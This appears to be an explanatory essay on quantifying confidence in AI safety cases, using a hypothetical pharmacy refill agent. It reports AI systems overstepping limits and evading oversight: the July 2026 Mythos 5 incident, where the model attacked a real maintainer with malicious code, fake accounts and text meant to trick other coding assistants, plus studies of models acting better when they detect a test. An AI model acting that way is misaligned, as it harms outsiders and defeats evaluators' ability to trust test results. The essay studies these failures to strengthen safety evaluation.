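After release, developers can adjust the system as errors come to light, which statisticians call online recalibration. Gibbs and Candès published a version for conformal prediction in 2021. The same idea can control the monitor that sends the refill agent's riskier orders to a physician. Let c be the monitor's level of caution, where 0 is the lowest setting and at 1 or above every order goes to a physician. After each order, the monitor updates c by the rule

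new c = c + γ(e − α),

and resets it to 0 if it falls below that. Here e is 1 if the monitor released a harmful order and 0 otherwise, α is the permitted rate, and γ sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.0001 and γ = 0.1, a harmful order raises c by about 0.1, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.00001.

Caution can't rise above 1 + γ, because at 1 the monitor releases nothing and so makes no more errors. Adding up all the adjustments over T requests, starting from c₁, therefore gives

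harmful orders released ≤ αT + (1 + γ − c₁)/γ.

If c₁ is 0.5, the monitor will release at most 10 + 6 = 16 harmful orders in a year of 100,000 requests. This holds however the requests change, even if an attacker chooses them.

The monitor achieves this only by reacting to harm that has already happened, so online recalibration offers no protection against a harm that must not happen even once. If the monitor detects nothing wrong with orders based on the hospital's abbreviation, it will release about six harmful ones, over roughly two days, before it sends everything to physicians. This estimate assumes that somebody notices each harmful order before the next request arrives. If injuries take a month to trace, about 80 patients will have received harmful orders before the first adjustment. The monitor also becomes more permissive when no errors occur, so a new problem after half a year without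 one could cause 11 harmful orders instead of six.

### The best-looking of many candidates

Developers usually build many versions of a system and release the one that scores best. Suppose they train 100 versions of the refill agent and don't know that every one places a harmful order in one request in 1,000, ten times the limit. Their estimator gives each version a rate whose natural logarithm is right on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so a typical estimate is too high or too low by a factor of two or three.

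The lowest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The version with the lowest estimated rate therefore appears about e^2.5 ≈ 12 times safer than it is, and its estimate of one in 12,000 meets the limit. In about two out of three such sets of 100 unacceptable versions, at least one will seem acceptable.

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Each estimate is unbiased by itself, but the lowest one tends to be too low by chance. If the versions really differ, the chosen one is probably still among the better ones, just not as good as its estimate suggests. The choice itself gets worse when the developers have tested some versions less than others, because estimates based on little testing vary more, which makes the least tested versions more likely to have the lowest estimate.

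Smith and Winkler's remedy is to choose by posterior means, which combine each estimate with a prior about how much the versions differ. Suppose the logarithms of the true rates have a standard deviation of 1, the same as the estimator's errors. On the logarithmic scale, about half of any apparent difference is then real. The best-looking of 100 versions appears 35 times safer than a typical one, but only about six times safer by posterior means. If all the versions are equally dangerous and the prior reflects this, every posterior mean stays at one in 1,000.

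Posterior means avoid the curse because they are already conditioned on all the scores. Given those scores, a version's expected failure rate is its posterior mean, whichever version the developers choose. Knowing that a version ranked first adds no information, because the scores determine its rank.

That argument needs a correct prior. If the developers assume a standard deviation of 1 when the versions are all alike, they correct only half of the error, and the winner still appears 3.5 times safer than it is. An estimator that was well calibrated on last year's systems assumes that new systems differ as much as those did, so when it is applied to 100 near-copies of one agent, it will treat too much of the noise as real differences between them.

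A fresh test is usually the better remedy because it doesn't depend on a prior. The developers test the winner on requests that played no part in choosing it. In 30,000 such requests, this winner would place about 30 harmful orders. But if it fails and they try the runner-up, and then the next version, the fresh tests become part of the selection. To keep the total risk of a false pass at 5% across ten attempts, they should require about 53,000 requests without a failure each time.

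### Training against the estimator

Picking the best-scoring of many random versions exaggerates its safety, but the exaggeration grows fairly slowly with the number of versions. Even the best of a million would appear only about 130 times safer than it is. Training a system to improve its score selects much more strongly, because each step moves the weights in a direction that raises the estimated safety, whether or not the system gets safer.

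A simple model shows the difference. Suppose the estimator's error is the sum of 100 small errors, each tied to a separate feature of the system, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total has a standard deviation of 1, as before. If training shifts every feature by one standard deviation in the direction that makes the system look safer, the shifts add up to 100 × 0.1 = 10. The system then appears e^10 ≈ 22,000 times safer than it is, although no single feature looks unusual. Finding such a system by random choice would take about 10²³ versions.

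Real training probably improves true safety as well, but the score doesn't show how much of a gain is real and how much is estimator error. This makes the plan to train a model against an estimate of its own catastrophic failures especially vulnerable, so a researcher at ARC asks for an "adversarially robust" estimator, one that stays accurate on a model optimised against it.

Nobody has built an adversarially robust estimator for a language model. Until someone does, developers should keep at least one estimator or set of tests out of both training and decisions about when to stop training.

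### Calibration by group

Another possible defence is to demand more of the estimator's calibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018. A multicalibrated estimator is calibrated within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap:

P(event | forecast = p, case in group g) = p, for every p and every g on the list.

The usual algorithm finds a group and a forecast level where the forecasts don't match the observed frequency, shifts those forecasts to match, and repeats. Each correction lowers the mean squared error by the share of cases it affects times the squared gap, so the algorithm eventually stops.

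If forecasts are calibrated both for patients with kidney disease and for everyone else, they stay calibrated when a clinic sends more patients with kidney disease, as long as each group behaves as before. Forecasts can also be calibrated for groups of systems, such as "versions that won a contest on this score", which would correct for the usual amount of luck in winning.

As with separate conformal thresholds, however, each group needs its own data, and groups that nobody listed get no protection of their own. To support the refill agent's limit for patients with kidney disease, who send 0.5% of requests, the developers would have to collect six million requests, which would take the agent 60 years to handle. Training against a multicalibrated estimator will tend to find errors in features that no group captures. Adding "systems trained against this estimator" to the list of groups would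 help only if the developers already knew how safe many such systems were.

### Systems that recognise tests

Fresh tests drawn from real requests would largely solve both problems if the system behaves the same on test requests as on real ones. The 3/n bound and the conformal guarantee both depend on this condition. If the system behaves better on calibration cases, they aren't exchangeable with real ones, and the conformal guarantee can fail even when the inputs match perfectly.

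Current models are fairly good at spotting tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked whether each was a test. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, assuming that the models answered honestly.

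If a model can distinguish tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.89, test results can be very misleading. Suppose the model's suspicion that it is being tested follows a bell curve of the same width in tests and in real use, and the model acts harmfully only when its suspicion is below some level. The table shows three such levels.

| Share of real uses with harmful behaviour | Share of tests with harmful behaviour | Factor by which tests understate the rate |
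|---|---|---|
| 95% | 46% | 2 |
| 50% | 4% | 12 |
| 5% | 0.04% | 140 |

Although a model that misbehaves frequently can't hide much of its misbehaviour, it could hide nearly all of it by misbehaving only when a situation looks very unlike a test. It wouldn't have to be good at recognising tests in general to do this.

A model's written answers are a poor guide to whether it has noticed that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activations of six open-weight models distinguished tests from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of awareness. The internal signal also hardly predicted which answers would mention a test.

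### The July 2026 incident

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and described the people it targeted as personas. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

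In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which AISI published in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the summary of earlier work from which the model resumed. They added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued the attack in three of 25 runs.

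Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model was probably engaging in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model described its surroundings as simulated.

They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in none of 300. If those 300 runs were independent and typical of real use, the 3/n bound would put Opus 5.5's rate below 1%. But the possibility of an alignment test came up much more often in the newer Anthropic models' reasoning than in that of Mythos 5, where it appeared in only 2% of runs. The investigators therefore can't tell how much of the drop is due to the newer models being safer and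 how much to their being better at recognising the test.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs. This result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs the model's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated. It might attack less often if its reasoning treated the targets as real.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

One way to check whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested is to tell it that it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. In *Value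 Leakage* (2026), a similar note reduced the influence of models' own values on their answers for almost every model tested.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. Both findings could be true, since a model may act on a suspicion it never mentions.

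A large change after the note shows that the model's behaviour depends on whether it expects a test. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may be indifferent to tests or may have recognised this one already. The check takes little effort, and developers could report it with every safety score. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card for Mythos 5.2 lacks such a measure. Anthropic's internal readings linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models, but the card gives little idea of how the model would have chosen without that awareness.

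Developers know that their safety arguments are vulnerable if models can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, based partly on an alignment assessment, that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

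### Tests made from real work

More realistic tests help. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built test runs that the tested models couldn't reliably tell from real deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misbehaviour from simulated deployment on the company's internal coding traffic. A related method takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the new model write another, but this may leave traces of the original model. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, the models' suspicion still depended on which company's model had written the original.

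Researchers with access to a model's internals can also try to suppress its awareness of being tested. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. They knew what behaviour to expect because they had trained the model to show it. A developer working with an ordinary model doesn't have that knowledge, and could suppress the wrong signal and get an unwarranted reassuring result.

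The most dependable remedy is to choose the test cases after the system has acted. In the last stage of Utah's pilot, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. If they pick those renewals at random and the AI cannot predict which ones, the reviewed cases are exchangeable with the rest, however good the AI is at detecting tests. Reviewing 10% of the refill agent's requests gives 10,000 audited cases a year, so supporting the limit would take three years without a failure.

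Such audits can't help anyone decide whether to release the system in the first place, and patients bear the risk while the evidence comes in. Good behavior under full review also doesn't show that the agent will behave well once physicians check only one order in ten, because the agent can notice that change too.

### Inputs written by models

A mechanistic estimator would work from the model's weights, which would avoid the problem of models recognising tests. But it would still need to know what inputs the model will receive, and analysing the model cannot reveal, for example, how many people will ask for help with homework. A researcher at ARC argues that developers can safely learn such things from samples, because nothing has optimised nature to mislead them. Training, by contrast, has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. The researcher's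 one stated exception is data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants misleading data.

This argument seems right for many of the refill agent's inputs. The share of patients with kidney disease may change, but it won't change in a way optimised to defeat an estimator. The argument is much weaker for text that other models write, because training has optimised those models too.

The July incident contains two examples of misleading inputs. Mythos 5 resumed its task from an automatic summary of its earlier work. The summary described real people and parts of the real internet as simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues had to correct this before their experiments. Mythos 5 also wrote instructions designed to trick other AI coding assistants that might read them.

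Model-written text can also carry unintended signals. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, every model asked rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and writing style accounted for most of this effect.

Suppose patients' AI assistants write one in ten of the refill requests that an AI agent handles. Even if the agent's developers learn the mix of requests accurately from past ones, an update to a popular assistant could introduce a new phrase that the agent misreads. Whether the change was accidental or strategic, the developers couldn't have predicted it from past requests.

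ARC's approach could be extended to treat any model that writes inputs as part of the system. The analysis would then cover that model's weights too, and only inputs from people and nature would be sampled. This is possible when one developer controls all the models. A pharmacy doesn't have the weights of the assistants its patients use, so it needs protection that holds for every input those assistants could send, such as the fixed list that blocks any order for a controlled drug.

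## How should the chance that the argument is wrong be counted?

A fixed list can block every order for a controlled drug, whatever a patient's assistant writes, as long as all the drug names were typed correctly. Any safety argument can contain a similar mistake, and its final estimate normally doesn't account for that possibility. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) proposed a simple formula for including it.

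### The argument-failure formula

Let X be the event that the harm occurs and A the event that the argument is sound. A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of harm if its argument is sound. The reader needs

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A),

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a million. The argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of harm is one in 100. Then

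P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 in a million. Ten of those 11 come from the possible flaw, so more work within the same argument would hardly help. If the analysts brought their own figure down to one in a billion, the total would fall only from 11 in a million to ten.

One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the risk as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree that this is true of risks in general, but a reported figure very close to zero has almost no room to fall, so practically any value of P(X | ¬A), the risk if the argument is wrong, will be higher. A critic could also object that using the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two doubts cancel.

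They also apply the formula to their own method. The method might raise a reported risk of one in a billion to one in a million. A reader who thinks the method is 90% likely to be wrong should still estimate the risk at about one in ten million, 100 times the reported figure.

P(X | ¬A) is usually the term people know least about. If the argument is flawed, the system may still be safe, and the reader is left with what they would have believed without the argument. For the refill agent, that might be the failure rate of similar agents that nobody has vetted. A regulator could measure that rate, but a new kind of system has no such record.

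### Two particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the probability below two in a billion per year. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have long caused similar collisions in space without destroying the stars.

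That analysis took about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%. The possibility of a mistake would add more risk than the analysis reported, unless the chance of catastrophe given a mistake was below about one in 1.5 million.

The safety case had a gap, and the collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed it out in 2005. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than physicists had assumed. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected upper bound on the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held.

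Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create dangerous black holes. In 2008, the physicists Giddings and Mangano analysed the danger and found no significant risk, but they did not publish a probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Anyone's chance of having made a mistake is far larger than that.

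Ord and colleagues asked how reliable the collider's safety argument would have to be. A catastrophe would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the product P(X | ¬A) P(¬A) must be below

1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000015.

Even if only one such argument in 10,000 is flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They stressed that these numbers were illustrations, but they found no plausible set that met the requirement without a substantial further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word. A physicist could reply that the 0.15% limit is easy to meet, because most flaws would leave the Earth as safe as before, as the gap in the strange matter argument did. That is probably right, but it is an additional argument that somebody would have to make and others would have to check.

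The same calculation is useful for ordinary systems. Suppose the estimated failure rate in the refill agent's safety case is one in 20,000, half the limit, but the actual rate would be one in 100 if the case were flawed. The expected rate then meets the limit only if the chance of a flaw is below about 0.5%. A reviewer can judge whether the chance is that low without naming an exact figure.

### How often are arguments flawed?

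Ord and colleagues looked for clues in the error rates of other careful work.

| Work | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals would retract if all checked as closely as the top ones | 0.1–1% |
| Drug doses in hospitals | 1–2% |
| Statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | 11% |
| Spreadsheets in real-world use | 88% |

They consider one in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance of a mistake per simple calculation. The figures measure different things. Journals leave many flawed papers unretracted, so the first row understates the problem, while many spreadsheet errors don't affect the conclusion.

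A reviewer can get a more specific estimate by asking separately whether the underlying theory is adequate (T), whether the model built from it is adequate (M), and whether the calculations are correct (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

With 99.9% confidence in an argument's theory and 99% in both its model and its calculation, the chance of a flaw is about 2%. All three kinds of failure have happened. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a physical theory that did not yet include radioactivity. A machine-checked proof can make it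 almost certain that the calculation is correct, but it doesn't reduce the doubt about the world model.

### Soundness first, numbers last

Safety engineers usually try to find the flaws in an argument before estimating how likely they are. Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building safety cases, puts this work in a fixed order. Their paper *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) sets the goal of "indefeasible" confidence, which means being sure that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

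The developers must first make each step deductive, so that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true as well. Suppose they argue that the refill agent's orders are safe because it avoids wrong doses and dangerous combinations. This follows only if an order can't injure a patient in any other way. The developers have to write that condition down as a "side-claim" and support it, and in doing so they may remember that a patient can be allergic to a drug.

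Evidence can't be certain in the way logic can, so the developers weigh it. One measure compares how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true and if it were false:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)].

A refill agent with a tenth of the permitted failure rate has a 74% chance of passing 30,000 tests, and one exactly at the limit has a 5% chance. The first agent is about 15 times as likely to pass, so a pass is fairly strong evidence that an agent has the lower failure rate. The first agent is only 1.2 times as likely to complete a week of use without a harmful order, because either agent would probably manage it.

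The next stage is a search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step of the case. A defeater can contradict a claim directly, as a record of a patient the agent harmed might. It can also cast doubt on the evidence, perhaps because the pharmacists who marked the tests were in a hurry, or on the inference, because the agent may behave differently outside tests. Until somebody resolves a defeater, the claim it casts doubt on counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. The developers can refute the defeater, change the system or the case, or accept it as a residual doubt after assessing the risk it poses.

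Language models can help search for defeaters. In *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), Viger and colleagues collected 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider's machinery.

Specialists disagree about how refuting a defeater (a reason to doubt the argument) should affect confidence in the argument. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe one view that it only restores the earlier level of confidence and another that it raises confidence above that level. Supporters of the second view sometimes report confidence as a count, such as "seven of eight doubts resolved". A developer could inflate this count by adding doubts that are easy to dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of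 such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the reasons for including or dismissing each one.

### An outside review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to a safety case published by Google DeepMind. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

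Part of the case rested on the premise that a scheming AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. The reviewers found counterexamples, such as the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. That harm involved no concealment and required only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks.

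The reviewers judged that DeepMind's stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They did not quantify the strength of this evidence, partly because the pieces of evidence overlapped. They did not assess confidence in the whole case because too many defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) remained unresolved. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

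Safety arguments for language models may not be able to meet the standard of Assurance 2.0 at present. Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, and they wrote mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls. Nobody understands a large language model that well. A reviewer must therefore either reject the system or accept some large residual doubts, and needs a way to judge how large they are.

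### Probabilities inside and outside the case

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) distinguishes between internal and external probabilities in a safety case. The refill agent's limit of one harmful order per 10,000 is internal because it is part of the top claim, and the developers have to support it with tests and other evidence. If a reviewer reads the finished case and is 95% sure that the claim is true, the 95% is external because it describes the reviewer's belief and is not part of the argument.

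Developers can include some of the doubt in the argument itself by stating a confidence level in its top claim, but the reviewer must still ask whether the tests were sound. Ord and colleagues point out that an argument can allow for mistakes in its parts but never fully for its own failure, because that would take a further argument, which could also be wrong. P(A), their term for the probability that the argument is sound, therefore always lies outside the argument.

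Leaving out the external figure weakens a safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a frontier AI safety case with a target of one in 10,000, like the refill agent's. The case lists among its open defeaters that this number was not derived and that confidence in it was not assessed.

### Doubts that add up

To get an external figure for a whole case, an assessor can assign a confidence to each piece at the bottom and combine them on the way up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on part of a hypothetical case about cyber misuse. The claim was that if criminals used the AI for a new type of cyberattack, the developer would detect it and take the AI offline within seven days. It had three parts, with confidences chosen for illustration:

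- monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day (0.6)
- the developer updates the safety case within five more days (0.9)
- the AI goes offline within one day after that (0.8)

The simpler way to combine them is to add up the doubts, which are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The total is 0.7, so confidence in the whole claim is at least 0.3. This lower limit holds however the parts are related. If they are independent, an assessor can multiply the confidences instead:

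0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.43.

Barrett and colleagues also included four side-claims, one of which was that a successful shutdown drill represents what would happen in a real emergency. With these included, adding the doubts gave a confidence of 0 and multiplying gave 0.2.

They then found that to reach 95% with equal confidence in all seven components, each would need about 99.3% by either method. By the same arithmetic, a case with 500 components would need 99.99% in each. Hardly anyone could justify such confidence in a forecast of whether executives will switch off a profitable product. Even 95% may not be enough, since the refill agent's case could tolerate only about a 0.5% chance of a flaw.

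These methods also penalise careful work. A developer who splits one vague step into five precise ones must add up five doubts instead of one, although the argument has probably improved. In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby, who had proposed both methods, stopped recommending them for general use. They observed that the results are always very low near the top of a case and hardly depend on the argument. Their new method combines claims according to the role each plays, so confidence can rise towards the top of the case if, for example, two claims address the same worry in different ways.

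### Fifty copies of one expert

Any method of combining confidences needs estimates for the claims at the bottom of the argument. To get them, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which played 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The panel ran for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to experts whose answers stayed consistent.

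They tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had known answers and had appeared after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, although the humans could use more recent news. Its forecasts were also less extreme than theirs. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because good calibration doesn't guarantee sharpness.

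The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters to the cyber misuse case was true. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, 19%. When the researchers ran the panel ten times, the answers varied by only four to seven percentage points. The researchers wanted a repeatable method because human experts can vary a great deal, but repeatability doesn't show that the answers are right. All 50 experts shared the same weights, so an error in the model would appear in every role, and nobody yet knows which of the eight defeaters are true.

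### A second line of argument

A case can rest on more than one argument. In the example at the start, suppose the analysts add a second argument that also has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the two are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls from 11 in a million to about one in a million.

Giddings and Mangano's analysis of black holes combined several arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. They first argued that tiny black holes would decay almost at once. If that was wrong, black holes from the collider could still be dangerous even though those from cosmic rays were harmless, but only if black holes shed their electric charge quickly, which physics suggests they can't. If that was wrong too, either black holes would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or those from cosmic rays would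 already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues considered the combination significantly stronger than any of its parts.

The gain shrinks if the arguments share an assumption. Suppose both of the analysts' arguments depend on one premise that has a one in 5,000 chance of being false. That adds 0.0002 × 0.01, or two in a million, to the risk, and more arguments from the same premise can't remove it. Similarly, if the refill agent's developers test its orders and review its rules by hand, but use the same incomplete list of drug interactions for both, the two checks will miss the same errors.

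Littlewood and Wright studied this problem in 2007 with a probabilistic model of a safety case that combined testing and verification. In one plausible example, adding the second argument cut the doubt to a third, a much smaller reduction than would be expected if the two arguments were independent. They also found that a second argument can reduce confidence even when all its evidence is favourable. This can happen if the new evidence makes a shared assumption seem less likely to be true, much as a very long run of passes can make the tests look faulty.

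### Are the numbers worth having?

Graydon and Holloway, two critics of quantified confidence, examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in safety cases. *Assurance 2.0* reports that they changed details of the proposers' own examples and showed that every method could produce implausible results. They concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby say their new method avoids these counterexamples, but that would not show that its confidence figures match how often safety cases turn out to be right.

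Practitioners have mostly avoided putting a number on the chance that an argument is wrong. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases and found that they relied mainly on peer review, defeaters and checklists. Barrett and colleagues counted 13 interviewees with a negative view of quantitative methods and one with a positive view. Diemert and colleagues found the interviewees through their own professional networks, so they may not be typical, but their doubts about turning a qualitative judgement into a single number are reasonable.

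Confidence expressed in words has also been misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, where managers relied on risk figures that were far too low while engineers had serious worries that nobody had quantified. A sensible compromise is to use confidence figures to find the weakest part of a case and to test how much doubt there can be before a decision is no longer justified, but not to treat the overall figure as a measurement.

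For frontier AI, the greater problem may be how developers build safety cases. Feakins and colleagues faulted the template behind Barrett and colleagues' example for its missing argument. They also object more broadly that developers tend to test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and that testing is only one part of the argument.

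This matters for P(A) because a case based only on tests of the finished model has a single line of argument. If the model recognises the tests, most of the evidence could become unreliable at once. Records of how the developers identified hazards, chose the training data and limited what the system could do would rest on different assumptions. Developers would also have to make these records before the model was ready for release.

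## When is expected safety enough to deploy a system?

Every safety case leaves some doubt, and someone has to decide whether it is small enough to release the system. Safety-critical industries define safety as tolerable risk, meaning a risk that society accepts in a given setting because of what it gets in return. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, treats a one in 10,000 yearly chance of death as roughly the highest risk an industry may impose on a member of the public. It also expects operators to reduce the risk further wherever the cost is reasonable.

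### Integrity levels

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, uses the tolerable risk to set targets for how often a safety system may fail. Suppose a chemical tank would overfill and explode once every ten years if nothing stopped it, and the tolerable frequency is once every 10,000 years. An automatic shut-off valve may then fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The standard groups these targets into four safety integrity levels.

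| Level | Failures per demand, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The refill agent works all year round, so the hourly column is the fair comparison, even though the agent's limit of one in 10,000 resembles a figure from level 3 or 4. Ten harmful orders a year is about one per 900 hours, more than 100 times the worst rate that level 1 allows. This might still be tolerable, because each failure injures one patient, whereas a failed valve can destroy a plant.

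Engineers can believe such a figure for a valve because manufacturers have failure records for thousands of similar valves, and inspectors test each one at regular intervals. The valve also has a single, easily defined job. Software has no comparable records, so the standard mostly prescribes how to develop and check it, with stricter methods at higher levels. At level 4 it calls for assessment by an independent organisation. The link between those methods and the failure rates in the table rests more on experience than on measurement.

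A language model lacks most of this support. Nobody can write down everything it should do, and its developers usually can't trace a failure to a particular fault and remove it. New versions also arrive before the old ones have built up a long record. In the standard's tables, using AI to correct faults is not recommended at any level above the first. AI developers can still borrow the outside assessment, the investigation of incidents, and simple protective devices around the model, such as the fixed list that blocks controlled drugs.

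### Ten expected failures

Suppose an AI system fails on one task in a million and handles 10 million tasks a year. The expected number of failures is

10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10.

The same expected number can describe very different dangers:

| How failures arise | Chance of a year without any | Failures in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Each task fails independently, with probability one in a million | 0.005% | About 10 |
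| A flaw, with probability one in 1,000, makes one task in 1,000 fail | 99.9% | About 10,000 |
| A flaw, with probability one in a million, makes every task fail | 99.9999% | 10 million |

If failures are independent, more than 20 poisonings would occur in only about one year in 600. Hospitals can treat that many patients, and the developers can learn from the first few cases. Ten thousand poisonings in a week would overwhelm the hospitals before anyone had found the cause. Some regulators therefore set stricter limits for larger accidents than the expected number of deaths alone would justify. A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites allows accidents that kill ten or more people once per 100,000 years, but accidents that kill 100 or more must be 100 times rarer, at once per 10 million years.

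A good record provides little evidence about the last two rows of the table. One year without a failure would almost rule out the first row but leave the others about as likely as before.

Engineers call this common-cause or shared-cause failure, and it is a risk whenever they install a spare. For example, a valve that breaks unnoticed about once in 100 years and is inspected every year is broken 0.5% of the time on average, so it fails on one demand in 200. If two such valves broke independently, both would fail on only about one demand in 30,000. But if one breakdown in ten has a cause that disables both valves, such as a bad batch of lubricant, those breakdowns alone make the pair fail on 0.1 × 0.005 of demands, or one in 2,000. The second valve still helps, but the pair fails about 16 times as often as it would if the valves broke independently.

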